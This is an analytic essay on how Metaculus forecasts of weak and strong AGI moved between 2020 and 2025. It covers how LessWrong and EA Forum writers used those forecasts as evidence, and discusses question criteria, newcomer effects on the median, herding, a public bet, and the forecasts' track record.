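# Metaculus AGI forecasts as evidence in LessWrong and EA Forum timeline debates, 2020–2025

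## The two Metaculus questions and the first fall, after GPT-3

Metaculus is a public website where anyone can forecast future events. Since January 2020, its users have been forecasting when someone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a machine with the all-round competence of a human. Their combined forecast was often quoted in debates over AI "timelines", or estimates of when AGI will arrive. Many of those debates took place on two discussion sites, LessWrong and the EA Forum. LessWrong grew out of an online community interested in reasoning and the dangers of advanced AI. The EA Forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. The date mattered in practice to readers of both sites because research on making AGI safe has to produce results sooner if AGI is ten years away than if it is fifty.

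Metaculus's forecast date for AGI fell by almost two decades in 2020, rose most of the way back by late 2021, and fell again in 2022 and 2023. Whether any of those falls was a sign that AGI had come closer depends on exactly what people were forecasting and how the site combined their forecasts.

### How the date comes about

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin founded Metaculus. As Metaculus explains in its guide for forecasters, users state their probabilities directly instead of buying and selling, so the site is not a prediction market. When a question asks for a date, a user spreads probability over a range using up to five humps of adjustable weight. Someone who thinks AGI will come either by 2035 or not until the 2070s can draw two humps. If the range has an open end, the user can also put some probability beyond that end.

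The median of such a curve is the date by which the forecast gives a 50% chance that the event has happened, and the lower and upper quartiles are the dates for 25% and 75%. When 1,499 people had forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), the lower quartile was October 2026, the median April 2030 and the upper quartile April 2038, with 1.7% of the probability beyond 2199. Forum authors usually quoted only the median.

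The site's headline figure, the community prediction, is a median of all users' forecasts that gives recent forecasts more weight. According to a rule of thumb shared among LessWrong users, roughly √n new forecasts are enough to shift it substantially on a question with n forecasters. A shift that comes only from people joining or leaving, without anyone changing their mind, is a composition effect. In an example from Metaculus, Alex gives an event 80% and Bailey gives it 60%, so the community prediction is 70%. It drops to 60% when Cedar joins at 20%, then to 50% when Bailey withdraws.

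On questions that resolved in 2021, the Metaculus community prediction had a Brier score of 0.108, where 0 is perfect and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. That is a good record, but it doesn't cover the AGI questions, which can stay open until the end of the 2190s. In 2020 nobody had any way to score a forecast on them.

### Two questions under one label

Much confusion came from treating two Metaculus questions about AGI as one. Anthony (2020) opened the first, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (question 3479, here the "weak question"), on 18 January 2020. The second (question 5121, here the "strong question") followed on 23 August 2020. *Barnettian AGI*, a post comparing definitions of AGI, credits the strong question to Matthew Barnett, a Metaculus user.

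The criteria below for the weak question come from a copy in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020). Those for the strong question come from Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market that mirrors the Metaculus question.

| | Weak question (3479) | Strong question (5121) |
|---|---|---|
| Human yardstick | A typical college-educated person could easily do all of it | At least some humans could do all of it |
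| Conversation | Pass, reliably, a Turing test set at the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a 2-hour adversarial Turing test that allows text, images and audio |
| Language and knowledge | 90% or more on a robust Winograd Schema Challenge, such as Winogrande | At least 75% on every task, and 90% on average, in a question set by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Problem-solving | 75th percentile on the full SAT mathematics section (a score of 600 in 2016), from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | At least 90% of interview-level problems in the APPS coding benchmark right with a single answer |
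| Action | Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with under 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from human-readable instructions |

In a Turing test, judges converse with another party and try to tell whether it is a person or a machine. The Loebner Prize was a chatbot contest based on this test. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that takes common sense to resolve. In "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big," for example, "it" refers to the trophy. The video game Montezuma's Revenge gives rewards so rarely that learning programs long struggled with it.

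Both questions require a single "unified" system to meet every criterion. The system should be able, for instance, to explain its reasoning on a test problem, or report its progress while it plays the game or builds the car. This requirement is meant to exclude a set of specialised programs that merely share an interface.

The text of the weak question defined "an artificial general intelligence" in October 2020, but by March 2023 it said "AI system" instead, under a title about "weakly general" AI. Forum writers who called it "the AGI question" in 2020 were therefore following its text. Metaculus administrators also ruled that the Loebner test means an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, which makes it harder than a casual reader might suppose. A later quotation of the criteria on the EA Forum lacks the limit of ten SAT exams.

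The strong question changed more. It opened in August 2020, but its robotics test specifies a "circa-2021" model car, the Hendrycks question set appeared that September, and the APPS benchmark came out in 2021, so the first forecasts were made under different criteria. The criteria later changed again. The February 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* requires a 90% average on the Hendrycks set but no longer requires at least 75% on every task. Metaculus lets its administrators clarify an open question but tries to avoid large changes of meaning, to be fair to people who have already forecast. Even so, some of the movement in a long forecast series may reflect changes to the question.

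Barnett came to think the Turing test criterion was too loose. The phrase "reliably pass" leaves open how many judges the machine must fool and how much the judges know about AI. His replacement was a separate question, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). The conversation must last at least two hours, and the judges and human participants must all have expert knowledge of how current AI fails. The machine passes if at least half the judges rate it more human than at least 20% of the real humans. These rules settle most of the ambiguity in the older wording, but only for one of the four tests.

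### Down to 2032 and back to 2047

In early 2020, with about 20 forecasters, the median on the weak question was around 2050, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. By August 2020 it was 2032. It was still 2032 in November, then drifted later, reaching 2047 by October 2021.

Those later readings come from commenters on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, an EA Forum thread from April 2022. Everyone there wrote simply "AGI", but the readings belong to the weak question. One reply describes the criteria as four tasks that are already almost solved. The opening post also reports a fall of six years to 2036, which implies a starting point of 2042. That matches the weak question, for which The Decoder gives October 2042 at about that time, compared with mid-2057 for the strong one.

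The timing of the fall suggests that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI presented in mid-2020, caused it. GPT-3 could write passable prose and pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, and it led many people to ask how far the same method would go with a bigger model. But there were only 20 forecasters at the start of the year, and the √n rule implies that four or five new forecasts could have moved the median a long way. The chart would have looked the same whether a few enthusiasts joined after GPT-3 or forecasters generally changed their minds.

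The rise in the median is harder to explain. Each year without AGI rules out the earliest dates, which should make the median later, but this effect is small. If AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, the median always stays the same distance ahead, so fourteen uneventful months should move it fourteen months later. It moved fifteen years later. Under the same assumption, the implied yearly chance of AGI rose from about 2.3% in early 2020, when the median was 30 years away, to about 5.6% in August 2020, when it was 12 years away. By October 2021, the median was 25 years away and the yearly chance had fallen to about 2.7%. Between August 2020 and October 2021, the implied chance of a qualifying system by 2032 fell from one half to about a quarter.

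A commenter on the 2022 thread wondered whether the cause was that OpenAI had not announced GPT-4. That might justify some drift, but it seems a weak reason to halve the odds. Another commenter argued that anyone who takes the forecast seriously enough to treat the new fall as news should also explain why the forecast date was earlier in November 2020 than in April 2022.

### What forum readers made of the 2020 figure

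Some forum users were wary of the Metaculus forecasts from the start. After half a year of heavy forecasting, Linch (2020) argued in *Some learnings I had from forecasting in 2020*, an EA Forum post of 3 October, that effective altruists overrate forecasters, including those with the best records. A reader asked whether this also applied to combined forecasts, and in particular how reliable the Metaculus median for AGI was.

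In reply, one commenter quoted the weak question's criteria, pointed out how far they were from the usual meanings of AGI, and said it was unclear how many forecasters had read them. Another thought most regular users were used to watching for gaps between a question's wording and its intent, and valued the Montezuma's Revenge test as the part that kept the question anywhere near AGI. Linch agreed that the criteria were very different from what the community usually meant by AGI, and had no strong view on whether a random AI safety researcher would forecast those criteria any better.

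The reader who had asked had mixed views of Metaculus in general. On some questions, new forecasts seemed to cluster around the existing median, but accuracy did not seem to decline when questions took longer to resolve after closing. Another participant defended copying the median as sensible modesty. The reader replied that copying may well improve each copier's own forecast, but that it dilutes the forecasts of people with relevant knowledge and makes the group's agreement look better founded than it is.

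LessWrong held its own forecasting exercise in August 2020. Three organisers invited users to post their probability curves for "human-level AGI" with Elicit, a tool from the research organisation Ought, and fourteen did. *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread* reports the combined curve, which weighted each forecast by the votes its comment had received. The combined median was 20 June 2047, and the most likely date was 2 November 2033. Individual medians ranged from June 2030 to after 2100.

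The gap between 2033 and 2047 came from differences in how people reasoned. Ethan Perez, one of the participants, put 25% on reaching AGI by scaling and combining existing methods, probably around 2029, and spread the other 75% evenly over the century in case AGI needed new breakthroughs. Another participant, datscilly, relied on a rule of thumb that GPT-3 hardly affects: something has a 50% chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has. Counting from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, often treated as the start of AI as a field, this gives a median wait of 64 years from 2020, with quartiles of 21 and 192 years.

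So a group with a reputation for expecting AGI early gave a median fifteen years later than Metaculus did that same August. (The weak question later reached 2047 too, but that is a coincidence.) The gap is most likely because the two groups were forecasting different things. The LessWrong organisers had left "AGI" undefined on purpose. Rohin Shah forecast "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an economic impact on the scale of the industrial revolution; another participant required that the machine make no "silly" mistakes; datscilly used Metaculus criteria, including the Loebner test. The medians of Metaculus's own questions differed even more. A commenter on *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread* cited a Metaculus question on when transformative economic growth would begin, and said its median had jumped from 2093 to 2189 within the past week.

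### The fine print

The central objection to using the weak question as evidence about AGI is that a system could meet every criterion and still be unable to do most people's jobs. The tests are all short, so a machine might pass each of them and still fail at work that runs for weeks, as much office work does. Requiring a single system to pass every test helps less than it appears to. As one EA Forum critic argued, a developer could train an ordinary language model further on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and Montezuma's Revenge. The result would be a single network that could talk about what it was doing but was no more general than before.

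The objection assumes that people were forecasting the question's criteria, but many may have been forecasting their own idea of "AGI". One EA Forum author, told that the question's definition was much weaker than "transformative AI", admitted to not having read it carefully enough. Forecasters seem to have done somewhat better. In early 2022 their forecast for the strong question was about fifteen years later than their forecast for the weak one, which would be odd if they had ignored the criteria in both. The gap does not show how many of them considered the SAT clause.

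The same news can shift forecasts whether people are answering the question's criteria or its label, so mixed readings don't make a forecast useless in argument, though some critics concluded that they do. They do make the date harder to interpret. A median of 2032 is weak evidence about when machines will replace workers if forecasters are answering the criteria, but much stronger evidence if they are answering the label.

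Defenders replied that a public forecast needs a bar that outsiders can check. The April 2022 thread's author conceded that the criteria were not quite what people meant by AGI, but thought the implications would be immense if any AI met them. The argument for a checkable bar is strong. LessWrong's undefined question produced a good conversation, but one commenter called its numbers meaningless, since "AGI" could cover anything from a set of services that replaces most menial jobs to a machine that matches every human at everything. The claim about immense implications looks weaker now. Later EA Forum commenters suspected that existing models could already pass the SAT and Montezuma's Revenge tests, at a time when most work still needed people. It would be better, as a LessWrong user proposed, to ask several narrow questions from different angles and look at them together.

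The criteria can also make the date too late. The question resolves only when someone publicly describes a system that meets all the criteria, and hardly anyone has a reason to produce one. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) identifies the Turing test as the hardest of the weak question's four criteria, because it is the only one that involves an opponent. Commercial chatbots fail it almost by design, since a judge can ask how to make a chemical weapon and recognize the machine by its polite refusal. A company could train a model to pose as a person, but only if it wanted to. The limit on SAT exams in the training data can also exclude a model that does the mathematics easily, either because it was trained on too many past exams or because its developer will not disclose the training data.

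The strong question adds further criteria that a capable AI could fail to meet. A LessWrong commenter imagined a Turing test that lasted only an hour and fifty minutes, or one without audio because somebody had spilled coffee on the speakers. The software might be good enough to build the model car, but the robot's hand too clumsy. The commenter thought the most likely obstacle was that whoever had the AI would not want to spend researchers' time on the tests.

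A confident and credible statement by the developers can settle either question without a demonstration. On the strong question, a panel of the question's author and two AI experts can also decide by majority vote. These provisions shorten the delay if a developer makes such a statement or the panel meets, but they don't help if the system lacks a robot hand.

The weak question can therefore give too early a date for AGI, because its tests are easier than most jobs, or too late a date, because no one has to run the tests. Nobody knows which error is larger. If the errors stayed constant, a sudden fall in the median would still be informative even if the date was wrong. But the errors depend on who is forecasting and how closely they read the question, and the group of forecasters could change quickly. In April 2022, some 60 new forecasters joined the weak question within days.

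## The falls of April and May 2022: new evidence, new forecasters or herding

Those newcomers arrived during the sharpest move in the weak question's history. Its median was 2042 or 2043 at the start of April 2022. It fell to 2039 by about 10 April, and was 2036 on 12 April, 2033 on 18 April and 2032 on 20 April, the same as in August 2020. The strong question's median also fell, from mid-2057 to 2045.

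In *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander linked the fall to three recent pieces of research. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 generated images from written descriptions. Google's PaLM was a very large language model. With Chinchilla, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind showed that developers had been training language models inefficiently and could get a better model from the same amount of computation.

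Alexander doubted that this was enough. The median had gone from about twenty years away to about ten, yet he could think of four or five equally exciting developments in the past decade. If each had halved the wait, twenty years would have shrunk to about one.

The change looks smaller as a probability than in years. If AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, a median of 2042 implies a 32% chance of a qualifying system by 2033, and the fall in the median to 2033 raised that to 50%. Such a shift is justified if the news was about twice as likely to occur if the system arrives by 2033 as if it arrives later. Chinchilla might be strong enough evidence, because it meant that any future training budget could produce a better model. DALL-E 2 is a weaker candidate, since none of the weak question's four tests involves generating images.

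The papers also can't explain the whole decline, because the median had already fallen by four or five years, from 2047 in October 2021, before any of them appeared. A LessWrong commenter who later looked at a chart of Metaculus forecasts placed the turning point around December 2021 but couldn't name an event to explain it.

### From a falling median to a fire alarm

Chris Leong opened the EA Forum thread *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* by noting that the Metaculus median for AGI had moved six years earlier, probably because of recent papers. He concluded that it was important to prepare for short timelines, for instance by speeding up alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). If the papers were the reason, readers could assess them directly, and the median added evidence only if Metaculus users had judged the papers better than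 the reader could. Anyone who revised their timeline because of PaLM, and again because the Metaculus median had fallen, was counting PaLM twice.

Many readers nevertheless wanted a number. In *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines*, Gaensbauer (2022) complained that several hundred people in effective altruism seemed to have moved to much shorter timelines, and that almost none of the dozens whose opinions Gaensbauer had read gave a figure. The reply began with Metaculus medians and a warning about the criteria and the recent inflow of forecasters. It also gave the quartiles, which were 2026 and 2044 for the weak question, so even after the fall the forecast implied a one-in-four chance that no system would qualify before 2044.

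The most alarmed post of that month, *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022), didn't cite Metaculus. In it, an anonymous LessWrong user gave a probability above 30% that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels within three to seven years. The user wanted leaders in effective altruism to have the movement campaign among AI experts for limits on computing power.

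One commenter initially cited Metaculus as evidence against the alarm, because its forecasts had barely changed in recent weeks. The author replied that the post was for people who could judge the papers for themselves, without waiting months for a moving average of experts to catch up. Another commenter then reported that the median had just moved from 2043 to 2039, and that the forecast gave a 30% chance of AGI within eight years. That was close to the author's own figure, although a system could pass the weak question's tests without being dangerous. A frequent Metaculus user thought an unchanged median meant little, because it was basically a poll and the question had attracted only three comments in a month. With so little attention on the question, a sudden move is also hard to trust.

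On 10 April the author withdrew the call for an alarm as rash and ill-conceived, but stood by the probability.

### A bet against the alarm

Barnett and Besiroglu (2022), in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, responded to the alarm with an offer of up to $1,000. Matthew Barnett, the Metaculus user behind the strong question, and Tamay Besiroglu bet that no more than one of these seven things would happen by a deadline:

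- An AI scores above 80% on every task in MMLU, the question set by Hendrycks and colleagues that the strong question also uses.
- An AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator.
- An AI solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems in the APPS coding benchmark with a single answer.
- An AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
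- A laboratory uses more than 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or $1 billion worth of hardware, to train one model.
- A robot reliably washes dishes, unloads them from a dishwasher and stacks them in a cabinet at close to human speed.
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026, and 3:1 odds in their own favour for 1 January 2030. Two LessWrong users accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 against their $500 on the 2026 deadline, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against their $500 on the 2030 one.

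Critics replied that someone could share the alarm and still decline the bet, since a person who sees a 30% chance of AGI within seven years has no reason to accept odds that are favourable only if the chance is above 50%, or above 75% for the 2030 version. Barnett answered that the milestones were far easier than AGI, so anyone who gave AGI a 30% chance should give them a much higher one. This seems right for the mathematics tests but not for the robot, since a dangerous AI might never need to handle dishes. Others objected that money is worth little to someone who expects a catastrophe. One remedy is for the sceptic to pay at once and collect later if no catastrophe has occurred.

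The odds were also weak evidence of Barnett's own timeline. Barnett thought the 2030 bet was more likely than not to lose, but at 3:1 it needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even on average.

Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, before the bet was formally lost, and Besiroglu followed on 23 December. In a retrospective, Barnett called most of the milestones poor predictions. Barnett downloaded the MATH problems and judged about 80% of them to be routine, and the previous best score was low only because it came from GPT-2, a small, old model. Programs could pass all the APPS tests without being correct. Only the dishwashing milestone still looked like a sound choice. About three years after the alarm, another commenter noted that AI had met all the benchmark and mathematics milestones but neither of the two "real world" ones.

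Barnett's timeline had also become much shorter, as the December 2022 post *Updating my AI timelines* explained. The change depended on the definition of AGI. In two years, Barnett's median went from about 2030 to 2025 for a system that does very well in college exams, and from about 2070 to 2047 for one that radically transforms the human condition. The same news moved both dates, but they were still more than twenty years apart. The weak question is much closer to the exam-based definition.

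### How far newcomers could move the median

In Leong's thread, Basil Halperin offered two explanations for the fall. Existing forecasters might have moved to earlier dates, or people who already expected AGI early might have joined. As a rough check, Halperin counted the forecasters and found that their number had risen from 284 to 354 in a month.

New forecasters can move the median even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 284 people each name a single date, spread evenly from 2027 to 2057, so that the median is 2042. Then 70 more people join, and all of them name dates earlier than all the original ones. The median of the 354 dates lies between the 177th and 178th. Because the newcomers take up the first 70 places, these are the 107th and 108th of the original dates, which puts the new median in 2038, almost four years earlier.

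Even this extreme case produces a smaller fall than the six years Leong reported. But it counts every forecast equally, which Metaculus doesn't do. The site's formula ranked forecasts from oldest to newest and gave the nth a weight proportional to e^√n, which is the source of the √n rule. With 298 forecasts, as on the weak question around 10 April, the newest 18 had about 43% of the total weight. In the hypothetical case, the 70 newcomers would have about seven-eighths of the weight, and the median would drop to before 2027. A much less extreme group of newcomers could therefore have caused the whole April fall.

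The median fell from 2043 to 2039 as slightly fewer than 18 new forecasts came in. Over the next few days, the number of forecasters rose from 298 to 354 and the median fell to 2036. By then it mostly reflected forecasts made in the previous few weeks. This does not prove that new forecasters caused the fall, because existing users who revise their forecasts also move to the newest end of the ranking. Metaculus could have separated the effect of new users from that of revisions by recalculating the median for the original 284 users alone, but nobody in the thread had that figure.

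Halperin thought that both kinds of change were informative, and that they would be equally informative in a market with real money. In such a market, newcomers who push the price too far lose money to people who know better. Metaculus users risk only points, on a question that may take decades to resolve. The newcomers are also unlikely to be a representative sample, because someone alarmed by reading about PaLM has a reason to enter a forecast that an unimpressed reader lacks. Exciting news will therefore tend to bring in people who forecast early dates, whether or not it is good evidence for those dates.

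### Panic and copying

Another possible cause Alexander named was "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", a post that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, published there in early April. Yudkowsky worked on preventing an AI disaster at MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He now expected an AI capable of causing such a disaster fairly soon and thought it would probably kill everyone. According to Alexander, the post contained nothing new about timelines, but its emotional tone affected readers much more strongly than earlier warnings had.

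Many of those readers forecast on Metaculus. An earlier LessWrong debate between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano had moved the forecast on a related Metaculus question by a few percentage points. Alexander, who admitted to being "kind of panicky" too, worried about an information cascade, in which people adopt a view because others seem to hold it, and so make it look better supported to the next person. He didn't know whether such panic could move the forecasts on a forecasting site.

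Even mild copying can greatly reduce the benefit of averaging many forecasts. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of 0.1, the average of 354 forecasts is about as accurate as the average of ten independent ones. When a question opens, Metaculus hides the community prediction for a while so that the first few forecasts don't bias the rest. But the weak question had been open for over two years, so everyone who arrived in April could see the median falling. At least one of its forecasters admitted to deferring somewhat to the community.

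The papers and Yudkowsky's post appeared within days of each other, so the timing doesn't show whether evidence or panic caused the April fall. The May fall is easier to interpret because a single paper set it off, and that paper bore directly on the resolution criteria.

### Why Gato was news for this question

On 12 May *A Generalist Agent* (DeepMind, 2022) presented Gato, a single neural network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. The Metaculus forecast fell again. Yudkowsky put the April fall at about five years and this one at about the same. The forecast for the strong question reached the mid-2030s.

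A forecaster on the weak question later explained why Gato mattered. They had forecast 2034 when the community forecast was 2042. They doubted that anyone would try to combine language and game-playing in one system more than they doubted that AI could pass the tests. If researchers never found that combination interesting, the question would stay open long after AI was capable of passing. Gato combined these tasks, so the forecaster moved to 2026.

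This was a careful reading of the criteria and a good reason to forecast an earlier date. But most of the change came from forecasters expecting a shorter delay between AI becoming able to pass the tests and a system actually passing them. That delay is little evidence of when machines will be able to do people's jobs, so a reader who took the May fall as a sign that AGI was closer would have been mistaken.

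LessWrong users disagreed about how much Gato meant for AI. Some called it a sub-human AGI. Others replied that it only imitated, since DeepMind had trained it on examples of successful play instead of letting it learn by trial and error. A member of DeepMind's own safety team was not at all surprised that one network could learn many tasks, since a tenth of the network could handle each one. Another commenter thought Gato had removed one of the last barriers to reaching AGI by scaling up existing systems. There was room to scale up, since Gato was smaller than GPT-2 and, by one estimate, cost about $49,000 to train, compared with more than $11 million for PaLM.

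### Were the falls predictable?

Yudkowsky was harsher, tweeting on 18 April that he was watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" that he had taken years before. In the same tweet he wondered whether Metaculus would give a saner answer if asked to predict its own forecast three years later. After Gato he tweeted that he had not changed his view at all, and that others had waited for an obvious whack on the head.

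In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, the LessWrong user Jotto999 objected that Yudkowsky had bet on AI a few times but had no forecasting track record. Jotto999 argued that to earn credit, a forecaster must state numerical probabilities in advance, about events clear enough that people will agree whether they happened, and do so often enough to rule out luck. Otherwise, a pundit who always warns of a crash can take credit for every fall in the market. Yudkowsky had said that putting his intuitions into numbers might make them worse, and that AGI timelines were bad for people's mental health. Jotto999 rejected both reasons. Good results on three-year questions about AI may not prove that someone can forecast thirty years ahead, but in Jotto999's view a person without them deserves even less trust.

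Yudkowsky replied that the April tweet had implied another fall within three years, and that one had come within a month. Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, defended him, saying that Yudkowsky had claimed only that Metaculus was wrong on one very hard question, not that he could beat it in general, and that there was nothing strange about such a claim. Bensinger also pointed out that Yudkowsky had publicly put his median "well before 2050" in late 2021, before Metaculus moved from 2052 to 2035. He thought this deserved only a little credit, though, because Yudkowsky had never given a full set of probabilities. That seems fair, since "well before 2050" fits a median of 2030 or 2042 equally well, and the weak question's median was already before 2050 at the time.

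Another commenter, artifex, argued that Yudkowsky's prediction was too easy. Artifex gave an 80% chance that the median on the general AI question would move at least five years earlier at some point in the next three years, and an 85% chance that it would move at least five years later. A large move was a safe prediction for anyone who knew how volatile the median was. It was June 2036 in July 2022, July 2043 in September, and later March 2038, so both moves soon happened.

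Yudkowsky's complaint rests on the sound principle that a rational forecaster's probability for a fixed date should not drift in a predictable direction. Someone who gives AGI by 2042 a 50% chance today, but knows they will give it 60% next year, should say 60% now. More generally, today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold next year, weighted by how likely each is.

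Unlike the probability of AGI by a fixed date, the median date can drift predictably. Suppose that AGI has the same chance of arriving every year and that the median is twenty years away, in 2042. The chance of arrival in the first year is then 3.4%. If AGI arrives that year, the probability of arrival by 2042 rises to 100%, and if it doesn't, the probability falls to 48.2%. The weighted average is still 50%, so the probability has no predictable drift. But in the 96.6% of cases where AGI doesn't arrive that year, the median moves to 2043. A forecaster can therefore be almost sure that next year's median will be a year later without making any mistake.

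This predictable drift is towards later dates, so it can't justify a long series of falls. But there had been no such series on the weak question. Its forecast date had a long rise up to October 2021, which one of Yudkowsky's defenders overlooked in saying that the forecasts only ever got shorter. The April fall only restored the 50% chance of a qualifying system by 2032 that forecasters had given in August 2020. This looks more like a crowd overreacting in both directions than one slowly catching up with Yudkowsky.

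Artifex agreed that Metaculus medians sometimes move in ways a good forecaster could foresee, and blamed a lack of effort. Only 601 people had earned more than 1,000 points on the site, almost all of them unpaid, and they had thousands of questions to keep up to date. At one point the AGI forecast implied a 4% chance that someone had already built AGI. Asking Metaculus to forecast itself, as Yudkowsky proposed, would be a good way to look for predictable errors, as long as the question was about the probability of AGI by a fixed year rather than the median date.

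## GPT-4 and the reversals up to 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Ten days later, Leong (2023) posted *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* on both forums, reporting that the weak question's median was a little over two years away and the strong question's about ten. The strong median had been July 2043 in September 2022, so it had moved about ten years earlier in six months. Leong, who had also started the April 2022 thread, found this concerning and ended the post by asking whether it was the "fire alarm" for AGI.

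The phrase comes from Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). The essay describes a 1968 experiment in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky thought that people hesitate mainly because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but people can leave without embarrassment because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it too. He argued that there would be no such alarm for AGI.

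Ben Pace, a LessWrong user, answered Leong's question with "obviously not", because most governments didn't know that Metaculus existed. Another reader objected that an alarm still rings even if everyone in the room is deaf. Pace replied that on LessWrong the phrase refers to the effect an alarm has on people. Pace was right in that sense, because the people who saw the median were mostly forum readers who didn't need permission to worry about AI.

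### A straight line to October 2025

A LessWrong commenter, Gabe M, plotted the strong median against the date of each forecast and fitted a straight line. The median had fallen by 5.5 years per calendar year. At that rate, the forecast date would meet the current date on 9 October 2025, and Gabe M read that meeting point as the arrival of AGI. In the data from 2022 onwards alone, the median fell by 16 years per calendar year, and the two dates would meet on 31 October 2023.

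The first line fitted the recent data badly. Its slope and meeting point imply a median of about 2040 in March 2023, when the median was about 2033. It missed by seven years because the median had drifted upwards through 2021 and then dropped, rather than falling steadily.

Another commenter, dsj, warned that choosing a model can decide the conclusion in advance. In dsj's reading, which explains the data at least as well, forecasters made one steep revision in early 2022, and afterwards the median was roughly flat or fell slowly with a lot of noise. The median was already June 2036 in July 2022, so the peak in September looks like noise. A single step also provides no trend to extend to a date for AGI.

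Both of Gabe M's dates passed with the strong question still unresolved. In October 2025 the median forecast was 2033, the same as when Gabe M drew the line.

The method was flawed as well as the fit, because anyone who expected the median to reach 2025 should have forecast 2025 straight away. Some people made a similar argument against the fall itself, saying that well-informed forecasters should have seen GPT-4 coming. One commenter replied that, before the public could try these models, the announcements had sounded as breathless as the publicity for crypto scams, and that only direct use could distinguish GPT-4 from a disappointment like IBM's Watson. That reply is a reasonable defence of one large revision, but it gives no reason to expect another.

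### Eight years or three and a half

Christopher King, another commenter on the LessWrong post, noticed that the forecasts seemed inconsistent. On a separate Metaculus question about how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent AI will appear, the median was 42.6 months (about three and a half years), while the weak and strong AGI medians were about eight years apart. A superintelligence should be able to pass the strong question's tests, so strong AGI should come no later than superintelligence. But adding 42.6 months to the weak median puts superintelligence in early 2029, about four years before the strong median.

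Someone attributed this to different criteria. King replied that the criteria still required the gap before superintelligence to be at least as long as the gap between weak and strong AGI.

The contradiction is less certain than it looks, because adding two medians doesn't necessarily give the median of the total. Suppose weak AGI has a 60% chance of arriving in 2025 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2045. Suppose also that, whichever year it arrives, superintelligence has a 60% chance of following 3.5 years later and a 40% chance of following 20 years later. The median for weak AGI is then 2025 and the median gap is 3.5 years. But superintelligence arrives by 2029 only if weak AGI arrives in 2025 and the gap is 3.5 years, which has a 36% chance, so the median for superintelligence is 2045.

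The actual forecasts were skewed in the same way. In October 2025, the page for Anthony's weak question showed a median gap of 32.8 months between weak AGI and superintelligence, with an upper quartile of 135 months. But the median dates for weak and strong AGI were 68 months apart. About 1,800 people forecast on the strong question and 332 on the gap question, so the mismatch doesn't prove that any individual held contradictory views. Still, an author could make progress after weak AGI look much faster or slower by choosing which question to quote.

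### How good had the forecasts been?

On the EA Forum, Guy Raveh downvoted Leong's post and argued that Metaculus forecasts of AGI were no more informative than flipping a coin to choose between two periods. Gabriel Mukobi asked what "chance" meant, since spreading the probability of AGI evenly over all future years would obviously be worse than the Metaculus forecast. Vasco Grilo then posted the site's track record on yes/no questions.

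The record uses Brier scores. Each score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The community prediction averaged 0.145 over 334 questions one year before resolution and 0.133 over 57 questions three years before. Five years before, it averaged 0.278, but over only eight questions.

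Forecasts shouldn't normally be better three years ahead than one year ahead. Grilo pointed out that questions that stay open longer tend to be about events that happen less often, which are easier to score well on. If one event in ten happens, a person who answers 10% every time scores 0.09 without knowing anything about the individual questions. By the same formula, if 16% of the events happened, answering 16% every time would score about 0.133. So the three-year figure may be due more to easy questions than to forecasting skill.

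On AI questions alone, the community scored 0.240 six months ahead (21 questions) and 0.254 one year ahead (13 questions). Answering 50% to every question would have scored about as well, though the sample is so small that a few surprises could explain the result. Only one AI question had a forecast from three years ahead.

Metaculus defended its record later in 2023, after a separate analysis had called its AI forecasts close to chance. Over all 64 resolved yes/no questions about AI, the community prediction scored 0.207, which Metaculus argued was well short of perfect but clearly better than chance. Even a forecaster whose probabilities are exactly right does worse than 0.207 on questions where the true probability is between 30% and 70%. The figure isn't directly comparable with Grilo's because Metaculus averaged each forecast over the whole time the question was open, including the final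 stretch, when the answer is often becoming clear.

Metaculus also scored 88 AI questions that forecasters answer with a value on a scale, a format closer to that of the AGI questions. The method turns each forecast into a series of yes/no forecasts, such as "before 2030" and "before 2031", and averages their Brier scores. The community scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly. Metaculus acknowledged that a good record across these questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular one.

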